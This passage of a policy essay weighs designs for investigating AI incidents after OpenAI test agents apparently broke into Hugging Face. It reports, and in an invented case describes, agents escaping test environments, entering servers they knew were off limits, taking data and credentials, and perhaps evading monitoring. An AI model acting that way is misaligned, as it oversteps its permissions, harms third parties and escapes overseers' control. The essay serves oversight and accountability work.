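Neither bill seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, and it had gained two Democratic cosponsors by late August. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the same committee in September. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also create a power to stop a model rather than to investigate it. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports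 that the Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

### What the official inquiries obtained

On 3 August, without waiting for new laws, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and warned that a court could punish the company for destroying them. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests that prompt models to attempt complex attacks until it could run them safely. The letter covered much more than the METR agreement did, including earlier break-ins, complaints about safeguards and OpenAI's own internal investigation.

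A week later, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter in which 29 members of the House asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions. According to Casar (2026), OpenAI's reply on 31 August revealed improper isolation of the tests and other security errors, but the company did not release the logs. The members had asked for official oversight, but OpenAI referred them to its own publications, technical reports by other companies, and the METR and Redwood investigation, whose limits OpenAI had set.

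According to Casar, OpenAI had still not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, what had happened to the stolen data and credentials, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident. The METR team could not have answered most of these questions, because the agreement did not cover them.

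In September, Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until the 24th to answer his questions about the limits on the METR inquiry. Senator Hawley's request was more formal because he chairs a Senate subcommittee and was opening an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he also asked for a wide range of documents on the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. No reply to either senator appears to be public. A letter from individual members has no legal force, but a committee can issue subpoenas if enough of its members agree. IAPP reports that House Democrats have discussed creating a select committee on AI with subpoena power, though it could not start work before the new Congress meets in January.

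#### The states' subpoenas

Alabama was the first state known to have subpoenaed OpenAI over the July attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, including all documents on the attack and on any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model. OpenAI must list every document it withholds as legally privileged, with the author, the recipients and the reason. It had until 14 September to comply, according to Gizmodo (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general disclosed his own subpoena on 1 October. Delaware's justice department then served one too, a year after it had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

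Nobody outside these offices and OpenAI seems to know what the company has handed over. Prosecutors usually keep such material confidential unless they sue, so the public and other developers may learn nothing from evidence that the METR team would have welcomed.

The states are also asking a narrower question than a safety investigator would. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the office wants to know whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection laws. The office could win such a case without learning why agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of bounds.

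The office also did not design its procedure for this kind of evidence. The subpoena's standard instructions call for documents as single-page images, with at most 1,000 in a folder, along with searchable text. If the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts averaged ten million tokens each, and a page held 650 tokens, they would fill 20 million pages and 20,000 folders. OpenAI and Alabama can agree on a more sensible format, but the office would still have to make sense of the contents.

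### The National Transportation Safety Board

People who want an official investigator for AI most often propose copying the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so that it could criticise the department and the aviation regulator inside it. The board cannot write rules or impose fines for unsafe flying. It publishes a probable cause and sends recommendations, which the department must answer within 90 days but may reject.

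Both bills in Congress would put AI incidents under the Department of Commerce instead. The FRONTIER Act would also have Commerce license the organisations that assess the largest developers. If a model caused harm soon after one of these organisations approved it, Commerce would be judging the work of its own licensee. The transportation board avoids this conflict because it approves neither aircraft nor the people who inspect them.

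The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter property and take possession of wreckage. With equivalent powers, investigators of an AI incident could copy transcripts and training records before the developer chose which to hand over. But a subpoena cannot produce records that nobody made. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, Boeing could find no record of the work its staff had done on that panel.

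#### How the party system works

The board has only about 400 employees and cannot keep an expert on every aircraft part. It therefore lets organisations with relevant knowledge join an investigation as parties. In a plane crash, these typically include the manufacturer, the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union, while the aviation regulator takes part by right. An investigator employed by the board is in charge, and the work goes roughly like this:

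1. Each party sends technical staff, who join groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders. It may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation.
2. The groups gather facts under the board's direction, and the parties can check the factual reports for errors.
3. Each party may submit its own written view of the cause, which the board places on the public record.
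4. The board's staff analyse the evidence without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

OpenAI had much more control over the Hugging Face inquiry than it would have had as a party. It would still have explained its systems and corrected factual errors, but it would have given its opinions about the cause in a separate document under its own name rather than in comments on the investigators' drafts.

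#### Criticism of the party system

Manufacturers and airlines often face lawsuits over the crashes they help to investigate. At the end of the 1990s the research organisation RAND studied the system at the board's request and warned that this conflict of interest could make their help unreliable, particularly in complicated cases. Relatives of the dead also complain that the companies have access to the evidence during the investigation while the families' own experts are excluded.

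The investigation of USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, supports both the critics and the defenders. Boeing used its place in the inquiry to promote an explanation that suited it, that the pilots had probably pushed the wrong rudder pedal. After more than four years, the board rejected that explanation and concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. But the board depended heavily on Boeing's knowledge of the valve, and a less persistent investigator might have given up.

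Defenders reply that the parties watch one another. A pilots' union has good reason to object when a manufacturer blames the crew. The board can also punish parties that break the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account, which pointed to the driver's inattention. The board finished the inquiry without Tesla and criticised both the driver and the company's automated steering. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave journalists details from the inquiry into the Alaska Airlines panel.

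The system would be weaker in an AI inquiry with only one party. Nobody else at OpenAI's offices had the knowledge or the motive to dispute the company's explanations. Hugging Face could have disputed some of them, since it had its own record of the attack and would not have wanted the blame. In Anthropic's case, Irregular could have contested any suggestion that its test environment explained everything. But neither company knew how the developer had trained its models, so the investigating body would still need outside experts for the central question. RAND similarly advised the transportation board to draw more on universities and government laboratories.

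### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board of this kind for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and private companies. No statute established the board or gave it subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

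The board still produced one excellent investigation. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, and later admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked when it would. The board's report, published the next month, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

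Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate, since the government was both the victim and a major customer. The case shows that a board without subpoena power can sometimes get useful evidence. But the board never published a review of the SolarWinds attack, one of the most serious in American history, even though the order that created the board told it to start there. Several members worked for technology companies, so some had to withdraw when a competitor or customer came under review.

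In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside American telephone networks, and did not finish. Because Congress had not created the board, the administration could end its work with a memo.

A law would make such a board harder to abolish but would not fully protect its members. President Trump dismissed a member of the transportation board in May 2025, and the Texas governor replaced members of the state's forensic commission during the Willingham inquiry. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protection that had made many agency officials hard to remove. A law can at least keep the board's staff, budget and duty to publish in place after its members are gone.

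### Learning and blame

Witnesses who fear losing their jobs or being sued will probably tell an investigator less. Aviation investigators therefore try to keep accident prevention separate from punishment. American law bars the transportation board's reports from lawsuits for damages, so its members can write what they believe caused a crash without deciding who pays. But lawyers can still use the factual reports that the board's investigators prepare, and can obtain most of the underlying evidence themselves.

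Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI shows how the two purposes can conflict. The state asks the company to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that Alabama had also signed the letter asking the company to protect whistleblowers. The attorney general may have a good reason to want the names, since these employees could be his best witnesses. But an OpenAI researcher deciding whether to put a worry in writing now knows that doing so may lead to a call from a prosecutor. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the transportation board, had the same concern in the Alaska Airlines case. She wrote to senators that attention to the names of Boeing's workers might discourage them from talking, and she told her staff to protect their identities.

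Victims have good reason to object to this secrecy. The wholesaler in the invoice case has lost money to two frauds and needs evidence to recover it. A prosecutor may need to show that a manager knew about the danger and ignored it. If a safety investigation collects the evidence and keeps it secret, a negligent company could be better protected than it would have been without an inquiry.

The usual rule protects what people tell the investigator but not records that already existed. When a vintage jet crashed at an English air show in 2015 and killed eleven people, police asked the accident investigators for their interviews with the pilot and for film from cockpit cameras. The High Court released the film and refused the interviews. The US Air Force goes further and conducts two inquiries after a serious crash. The first looks for causes and promises witnesses confidentiality. The second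 collects evidence that families and lawyers can use, and receives the first's factual material but not its confidential statements. Running two inquiries costs more, and witnesses may have to tell their story twice.

The division suits AI incidents fairly well. A transcript is more like the cockpit film than the interview, because it exists whether or not anyone talks to investigators. Investigators could give victims the transcripts of the agents that attacked them, with the same protection for secrets as in any lawsuit, and still keep interviews with engineers confidential. Staff messages from before the incident should also remain available to prosecutors. An engineer's message about an alarm in June is evidence of what the company knew, and she wrote it without any promise of confidentiality.

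Moran's bill draws a similar line. As PolicyRisk describes it, the bill would stop anyone from using materials against a developer if those materials were created only to prepare the developer's report. Without that limit, a developer might put its whole internal investigation into the report and claim protection for all of it. But the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce fine the developer, so the official who received its candid account could also punish it.

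It is hard to tell how much candour depends on legal protection. The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to the METR team were forthcoming without any, but OpenAI had approved the conversations, and the agreement excluded the questions most likely to get somebody into trouble. The researchers might have been less forthcoming if an investigator had asked who ignored the warnings in May.

Deciding who leads an investigation is harder when the incident may be a crime. If the attorney general decides that someone may have caused a plane crash intentionally, the transportation board gives the FBI the lead. That test works badly when an AI agent carries out an attack that it knew was forbidden but that nobody at the company intended. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A law on AI incidents would have to settle who takes charge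 in such a case. Otherwise, prosecutors and safety investigators could spend the first week arguing about it while evidence disappeared.

### The case for and against a new agency

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, want a federal body modelled on the transportation board. Under their proposal, reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), the body could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the models, and work with outside experts such as METR. But it could open an inquiry only after a clearly defined trigger, and would have to limit the inquiry to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations of the same facts.

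By November, OpenAI had received demands from at least three states, two senators and dozens of members of the House. Many of the demands were for the same records, and none of the officials or states involved had published a technical finding. A single competent inquiry could have been less work for the company and more useful to everyone else.

But limiting an investigation to a single incident could repeat one of the main weaknesses of the METR agreement. A federal body should be able to trace a cause through earlier training and other incidents, even if it cannot search a company's files for unrelated faults.

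Other campaigners want Congress to investigate. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of organisations signed, called for an immediate inquiry and binding safety standards, arguing that voluntary alliances cannot compel anyone to take part. Congressional committees can already issue subpoenas, so they need no new law. But their members also have to consider elections, party leaders and television coverage, and few of their staff could read a thousand transcripts. Hearings are better suited to asking why Altman's company kept testing after an alarm than to finding out what its training had rewarded.

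Opponents of a new agency can point to the Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the transportation board in 1990. It received no operating money until 1998, and the White House has repeatedly proposed abolishing it. When it investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the drilling company Transocean resisted its subpoenas. The board won on appeal in 2014 and finished its report in 2016. If an AI investigation took six years, the models involved would have been out of use for five years by the time it ended. Even the transportation board commonly takes a year or more to investigate a major crash, while the METR team needed only weeks.

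Delay is a serious problem, but it is mostly a reason to give the investigating agency stronger powers, since voluntary inquiries are fast only when the developer wants them to be. A law could require developers to hand over transcripts within days and to continue during any appeal. The agency could also publish preliminary facts, as the transportation board usually does about a month after a crash.

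The shortage of investigators is harder to solve. A new agency would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and might end up with fewer capable people than METR. It could borrow investigators, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. A METR researcher with a federal subpoena would worry less about being invited back. Major incidents may be too rare to keep a large permanent staff busy, but investigators could examine near misses in the meantime. A team of thirty would be a reasonable start.

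Critics quoted by Common Dreams think the current proposals for oversight do not go far enough. Investigators arrive after the damage, and their recommendations may change little if nobody has to follow them. The transportation board has worked under that limitation for fifty years because airlines, manufacturers and the regulator usually accept its advice, knowing that passengers can choose not to fly. Public trust in an investigation may matter much less to an AI developer's next release.

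## Whole designs compared on one incident

Anyone designing an investigation has to decide on payment, information, checking, evidence and legal power together, because a safeguard that works well alone may fail when combined with others. Applying several complete designs to the same invented incident makes their differences easier to see.

A developer tests an agent by having it repair broken programs in a closed environment. One program needs a licence file that is missing. A mistake in the network settings gives the agent a way onto the internet, where it finds a freight company that uses the same program. It enters the company's server and copies the licence file and the addresses of 3,000 customers. Nine days later the freight company traces the intrusion to the developer.

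Investigators have to find out what the agent did, whether it knew it was out of bounds, and whether the developer missed earlier warnings. The reader can know the facts in advance:

- The test had 600 runs, and agents entered the server in three of them. In the first two they used its numeric address, so a search for the freight company's name finds only the third.
- In the third run, the agent wrote before entering that the server belonged to somebody else. An hour later, while copying the addresses, it wrote that everything was probably a simulation.
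- Seven weeks before the test, an engineer had reported unexpected internet traffic from the same environment. Her manager closed the report as harmless, and she has since left the company.

The developer would prefer to hear that a confused agent escaped once, through a fault nobody could have known about. An honest investigator who saw only part of the evidence could easily believe this.

### Four designs

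| | Developer and hired firm | Invited nonprofit | Chartered laboratory | Public board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the case | Developer | Developer, by invitation | Laboratory, under its charter | Board, under a law |
| Sets the scope | Developer | Contract | Laboratory | Board |
| Holds the evidence | Developer | Developer | Developer, with a copy at the laboratory | Developer, with a copy at the board |
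| Analyses | Developer's staff | Nonprofit | Laboratory | Contractors |
| Checks | Hired firm | Usually nobody | Second laboratory | Board's staff |
| Publishes | Developer | Nonprofit, after redaction | Laboratory | Board, except for classified material |
| Likeliest gap | Two of the three runs, and the warning | The warning | What the manager knew | What the agent knew |

#### The developer and a hired firm

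The developer can start within hours because it does not have to negotiate with anyone. Its staff search the transcripts for the freight company's name, find the third run and conclude that one agent got out once. Anthropic was also quick in July, when it published its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement, but its search had missed the fourth.

The hired firm compares the developer's draft with the transcript of the third run and finds no errors. It has done what the developer paid it to do, but a firm that validates findings looks for false statements and can easily overlook omissions. The draft quotes the agent's remark about a simulation but leaves out its earlier remark that the server belonged to somebody else. A careful firm would notice this if it read the whole transcript, but it would have no particular reason to ask about the engineer's report, because the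 draft does not mention warnings.

Outsiders can ask questions that the developer may not answer. In their follow-up letter to Anthropic, Casar and other House members asked whether anyone had collected the network logs of its test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. In the invented case, a full answer would lead to the manager.

#### The invited nonprofit

The nonprofit asks for all 600 transcripts. The developer first sends only the third run, but supplies the rest when the nonprofit points out that its report will have to state how little it saw. The nonprofit searches the transcripts for any outside connection, finds all three runs and publishes both of the agent's remarks.

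The contract covers only the agents' behaviour during the test. One of the developer's researchers mentions the engineer's report over lunch, so the nonprofit learns something important that it is not allowed to publish. It can write that the history of the test environment was out of scope, but few readers will guess what that means. Nobody else repeats the nonprofit's reading, so its judgment of what the agent knew depends on a few people who have spent the week talking to the developer's staff.

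#### The chartered laboratory

A chartered laboratory would have a legal right to developers' records, an income from a levy and its own board. Accounting provides a model for that board. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that the body that sets international accounting standards began in 1973 as a professional club. It changed after the American securities regulator refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 its board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it.

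OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A body the companies design themselves might resemble the 1973 club more than the 2001 board, so a legislature should write the laboratory's charter.

In the invented case, the laboratory sets its own scope and finds the three runs and the closed report. If the developer refused a request for records, the developer would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for evaluations. But the charter gives the laboratory rights only over developers. The freight company is planning a lawsuit and withholds its server logs. The engineer does not reply to emails, so the laboratory cannot establish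 what she told her manager, and reports that the evidence is insufficient.

Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company cannot pass an evaluation by withholding information. This works less well after an incident, because the manager would much rather read "insufficient evidence" than "ignored a warning". Their scheme would give the public only a short statement of each evaluation's boundaries, result and limitations, along with combined findings from many evaluations. After an incident, the public would also need an account of the causes.

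#### The public board

The board can summon the engineer and demand the freight company's server logs, which record three intrusions. Without those logs, a random sample of 60 transcripts would have only a 19% chance of including either of the two earlier runs. The engineer testifies that she warned her manager twice, once in writing and once in person.

The board employs few people who can interpret transcripts, so it hires the nonprofit. The nonprofit's researchers do not need the developer's permission this time, but they hope to evaluate the developer's next model. They write that the agent "may have been uncertain" about the server. That wording is defensible, and the board's members do not know enough about agents to challenge it.

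*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, because otherwise airlines tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A public board would provide this separation, but a contractor that needs the developer's goodwill could partly undo it.

### A combined design

Each of these designs is strong where another is weak, so it makes sense to divide the work:

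1. In the first three days, the developer contains the incident, reports it and preserves its records. It may publish what it knows, marked as preliminary.
2. In the first week, a public board opens the case, sets the scope and copies the records of both companies. It publishes the basic facts by the end of the second week.
3. From the second week to the seventh, a chartered laboratory looks for causes. Its staff have all the available information, interview employees and rerun the agent.
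4. In the third and fourth weeks, a case manager employed by the board sends selected passages, in stages, to two readers who do not know the developer's explanation.
5. From the sixth week to the eighth, a second laboratory draws its own random sample from the complete records and analyses it without seeing the first laboratory's answers.
6. In the last two weeks, the developer corrects factual errors and can submit its own view for publication as a separate document. A neutral panel rules on redactions, and the board publishes the report along with any disagreements.

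In the invented case, one reader concludes that the agent knew the server was off limits when it entered. The other answers "cannot tell", because of the remark about a simulation. The first laboratory then repeatedly restarts the agent from just before the intrusion, each time with more obvious signs that the server is real. If the agent keeps entering, it probably wasn't acting on a belief that it was in a simulation. The report includes both readers' answers and the results of the reruns, so anyone reading it can see what the evidence supports.

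#### Staff, time and cost

Nobody has run an investigation like this, so any estimate has to rely on costs from other kinds of work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) requested $145 million for the equivalent of 445 full-time staff in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). That is about $326,000 per person, including overheads. The estimate below assumes that AI investigators would cost twice as much, or about $12,500 a week each. The numbers of people and weeks are also assumptions.

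| Role | People | Weeks each | Total weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Case manager | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence engineer | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| First laboratory | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Readers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second laboratory | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Redaction panel | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | | 80 |

Eighty weeks of work is roughly three times what METR put into its eleven-week study of AI research at Anthropic, and it would cost about $1 million.

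Wijk and colleagues used about $67,000 worth of computing a day. If the two laboratories together needed 30 days of computing at that rate to read transcripts, they would spend $2 million. A thousand reruns would add $300,000, assuming each cost about as much as the Hugging Face team spent per transcript. With another 20% for secure rooms, travel and mistakes, the whole inquiry would cost about $4 million. Computing is the least certain item. If reading the transcripts took half or twice as much computing, the total would be about $3 million or $6 million.

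This leaves out the cost of having people ready before anything happens. Thirty people on permanent call would cost about $20 million a year at the same rate. Computing and other expenses for four inquiries would add about $11 million. The annual total of $31 million is about a fifth of what the NTSB is requesting, and comes to nearly $8 million per inquiry.

#### Objections to the combined design

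Five organisations would do what three people did at OpenAI. Each handoff between them would take time and might lose information, and each organisation could blame the others for a bad report. The design also depends heavily on the case manager. If she sends the readers the wrong passages, even careful judgments will be of little use. The second laboratory draws its own sample partly for this reason, but it may not find the problem until the eighth week.

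Staff at the two laboratories might also think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff and warn of an ideological "monoculture". Some members of the second team should therefore come from other fields, such as accident investigation or digital forensics, even if they need longer to learn the material.

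There is no evidence yet that the full arrangement would find more than a small, capable team with good access. A government could test this with a mock incident. A developer's staff would prepare records with planted facts like those in the invented case, and a three-person team and a group using the full arrangement would investigate separately. If the small team also found the two earlier runs and the closed report, the money would be better spent investigating more incidents.

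### Where the crime laboratory comparison fails

Crime laboratories handle thousands of similar samples, so Houston can slip hundreds of tests into its ordinary work and estimate how often its analysts make mistakes. An AI investigator may see only a few large incidents a year, which is too few to produce a useful error rate for whole investigations.

AI incident investigation also has no settled method that independence could protect from bias. A DNA section uses the same chemistry after it leaves a police department, but AI investigators are still working out their methods, and Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis "nascent". They cite work that uses language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arranges them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could have produced it. This helps generate hypotheses but does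 not establish which cause is correct. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. For now, investigators would often have to make that disclosure when explaining why an agent acted as it did.

An independent examiner can know as much about fingerprints as a police examiner does, because police departments don't design fingerprints. An AI developer does design its model, and may be the only organisation that understands how it was trained. The comparison therefore supports taking decisions away from the developer more strongly than it supports excluding its experts from the investigation.

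The models also keep changing. Kalkar and colleagues found that a leading developer releases a model about every two months on average. The next model would probably be out before the ten-week inquiry ended, and a one-year inquiry would end about six models behind. Findings about a particular test environment would go out of date quickly, but those about how training rewards rule-breaking might last longer. An investigator should rerun the important tests on the developer's current model before publishing.

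National security creates a problem for AI investigations that most crime laboratories do not have. Prosecutors ordinarily have to present forensic evidence in court, where a defence expert can challenge it, but a government may classify an AI report so that no outside expert sees it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how far incident reporting has already moved towards the security agencies. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and put the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering in charge of designing the reporting process.

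Security agencies are well qualified to judge whether an agent's attack method is dangerous. But a defence department that uses AI may not want the public to learn that a model it relies on ignores instructions. The investigating board should have members and staff who can read secret material, and the law should require a public version of its report that at least states the cause in general terms. Officials who want to withhold more should have to convince a judge.

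### The case for letting developers lead

A developer can stop the agent, warn the victim and search its own records before an outsider has signed a contract. In the invented case, even one day could matter to the 3,000 customers whose addresses the agent copied. The developer also knows what to look for. The AI Incident Database describes companies as among the organisations best placed to record AI failures, because they have the engineers and understand the circumstances.

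Developers can also be candid. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and it criticized its models more harshly in its later account of its hacking incidents than in its first. Gadinis points to Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI, in which the company has considered more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Employees may speak more openly to a colleague who wants to fix a fault than to an investigator with a subpoena. If outside inquiries become too threatening, companies may search less, write less down and discover fewer incidents. This is the best argument against taking every investigation away from developers.

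There are also far too many incidents for outsiders to investigate them all. A $4 million inquiry makes no sense when an agent deletes the wrong test file. Developers will have to handle nearly all minor incidents, and outsiders can check a random sample of that work.

The argument is much weaker for serious incidents. The AI Incident Database hoped to build a network of shared records, but after eight years companies still don't contribute as it had hoped. It attributes this largely to liability, since an incident report documents a harm that somebody could sue over. Gadinis admires much of what companies have built, but concludes that nobody independent checks whether they follow their own procedures. In the invented case, the engineer's manager may be among the people preparing the developer's account, and he has a strong reason to remember her report as trivial.

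Speed matters most at the beginning, so letting the developer lead for the first few days secures most of the benefit of moving quickly without giving the developer the final decision on scope or publication. Its engineers can still explain the system to investigators after that. Companies may keep fewer records, but a law can require them to retain transcripts and logs whether or not anything has gone wrong.

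### Capture, politics and delay at a public board

Gadinis argues that a federal AI agency could not be independent because its head would work for the president. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals, *Trump v. Slaughter*, largely supports him. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling applies to agencies with executive power. The Court left open the possibility of protecting officials at other agencies from dismissal, but did not define where executive power begins.

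A board that only investigated and made recommendations would therefore have a better claim to protection from dismissal than one that could also impose fines, but it would be unwise to rely on this. The dissenting justices listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose leaders were now exposed, although it writes no rules and fines nobody. An AI board that could issue subpoenas would have at least as much power. The NTSB has already lost another member, Todd Inman. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) reports that his dismissal left the board short-staffed with more than 1,000 investigations open. The White House alleged misconduct, which Inman denied.

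If the law required the board's staff to publish the factual record by a set date, a new chair in the invented case could delay a judgment on the manager but could not hide the engineer's report. A state could create its own board outside the president's control, although a governor might interfere with it.

Capture by developers would probably be harder to notice than a dismissal. A board that needs developers' engineers, hires from the same small group and employs contractors who want access may gradually come to see incidents as developers do. Publicly disclosing the contractors' other work for developers and rotating the lead investigators would help. Gadinis's standards board would be open to the same influence. It would also write rules and check compliance rather than investigate incidents, so someone would still need the power to summon the engineer.

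According to PubKGroup, Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued during the debate over President Biden's plan for a cyber safety board that timelines alone would make a "cyber NTSB" almost impossible. The NTSB took a year to investigate the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, but it issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. An AI board could likewise tell other developers about the faulty network settings within weeks while it continued to investigate what the agent knew, though its full findings would still be late if they came out six models later.

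### What a contract could provide now

Developers and outside investigators could agree on many of these protections without waiting for a law. They should do so before an incident, when neither side knows which questions will be embarrassing. A contract could contain the following terms:

1. It covers every incident above a stated level of seriousness for several years, so that an unwelcome report cannot cost the investigator the next case.
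2. The investigator sets the scope and may follow a cause to earlier dates, other models and training. Both sides record any later change and the reason for it.
3. The developer retains activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, the categories that Ezell and colleagues identify as most important. It deposits hashes of its transcripts, and the investigator draws her own samples.
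4. The investigator can run the models and use AI classifiers to search training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder.
5. A case manager from outside the developer controls what readers see, and a second team repeats part of their work.
6. The developer sees the draft to correct facts and protect fixed categories of secrets, but does not approve the conclusions. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR already sent companies a draft as notice rather than for approval, although they could withdraw from the exercise at any time.
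7. A neutral reviewer receives the full version. The private report that Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, compared with thirty in the public one, so a reviewer would have had plenty to compare.

Staged reading and blind re-analysis would be the easiest to adopt, since they require little from the developer beyond time and access. Running the model and searching its training data would require more from the developer and expose more of its secrets. A developer that refused those terms could still accept the other terms, and the investigator could publish a list of what it refused.

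The contract should also prevent either side from withdrawing once an investigation has begun, and name an arbitrator who can rule on disputes within days. Otherwise, an investigator denied a transcript would have to sue a company she depends on for future work. Even a good contract could not force the freight company to hand over its logs or the engineer to talk, and a developer with something to hide could refuse to sign.
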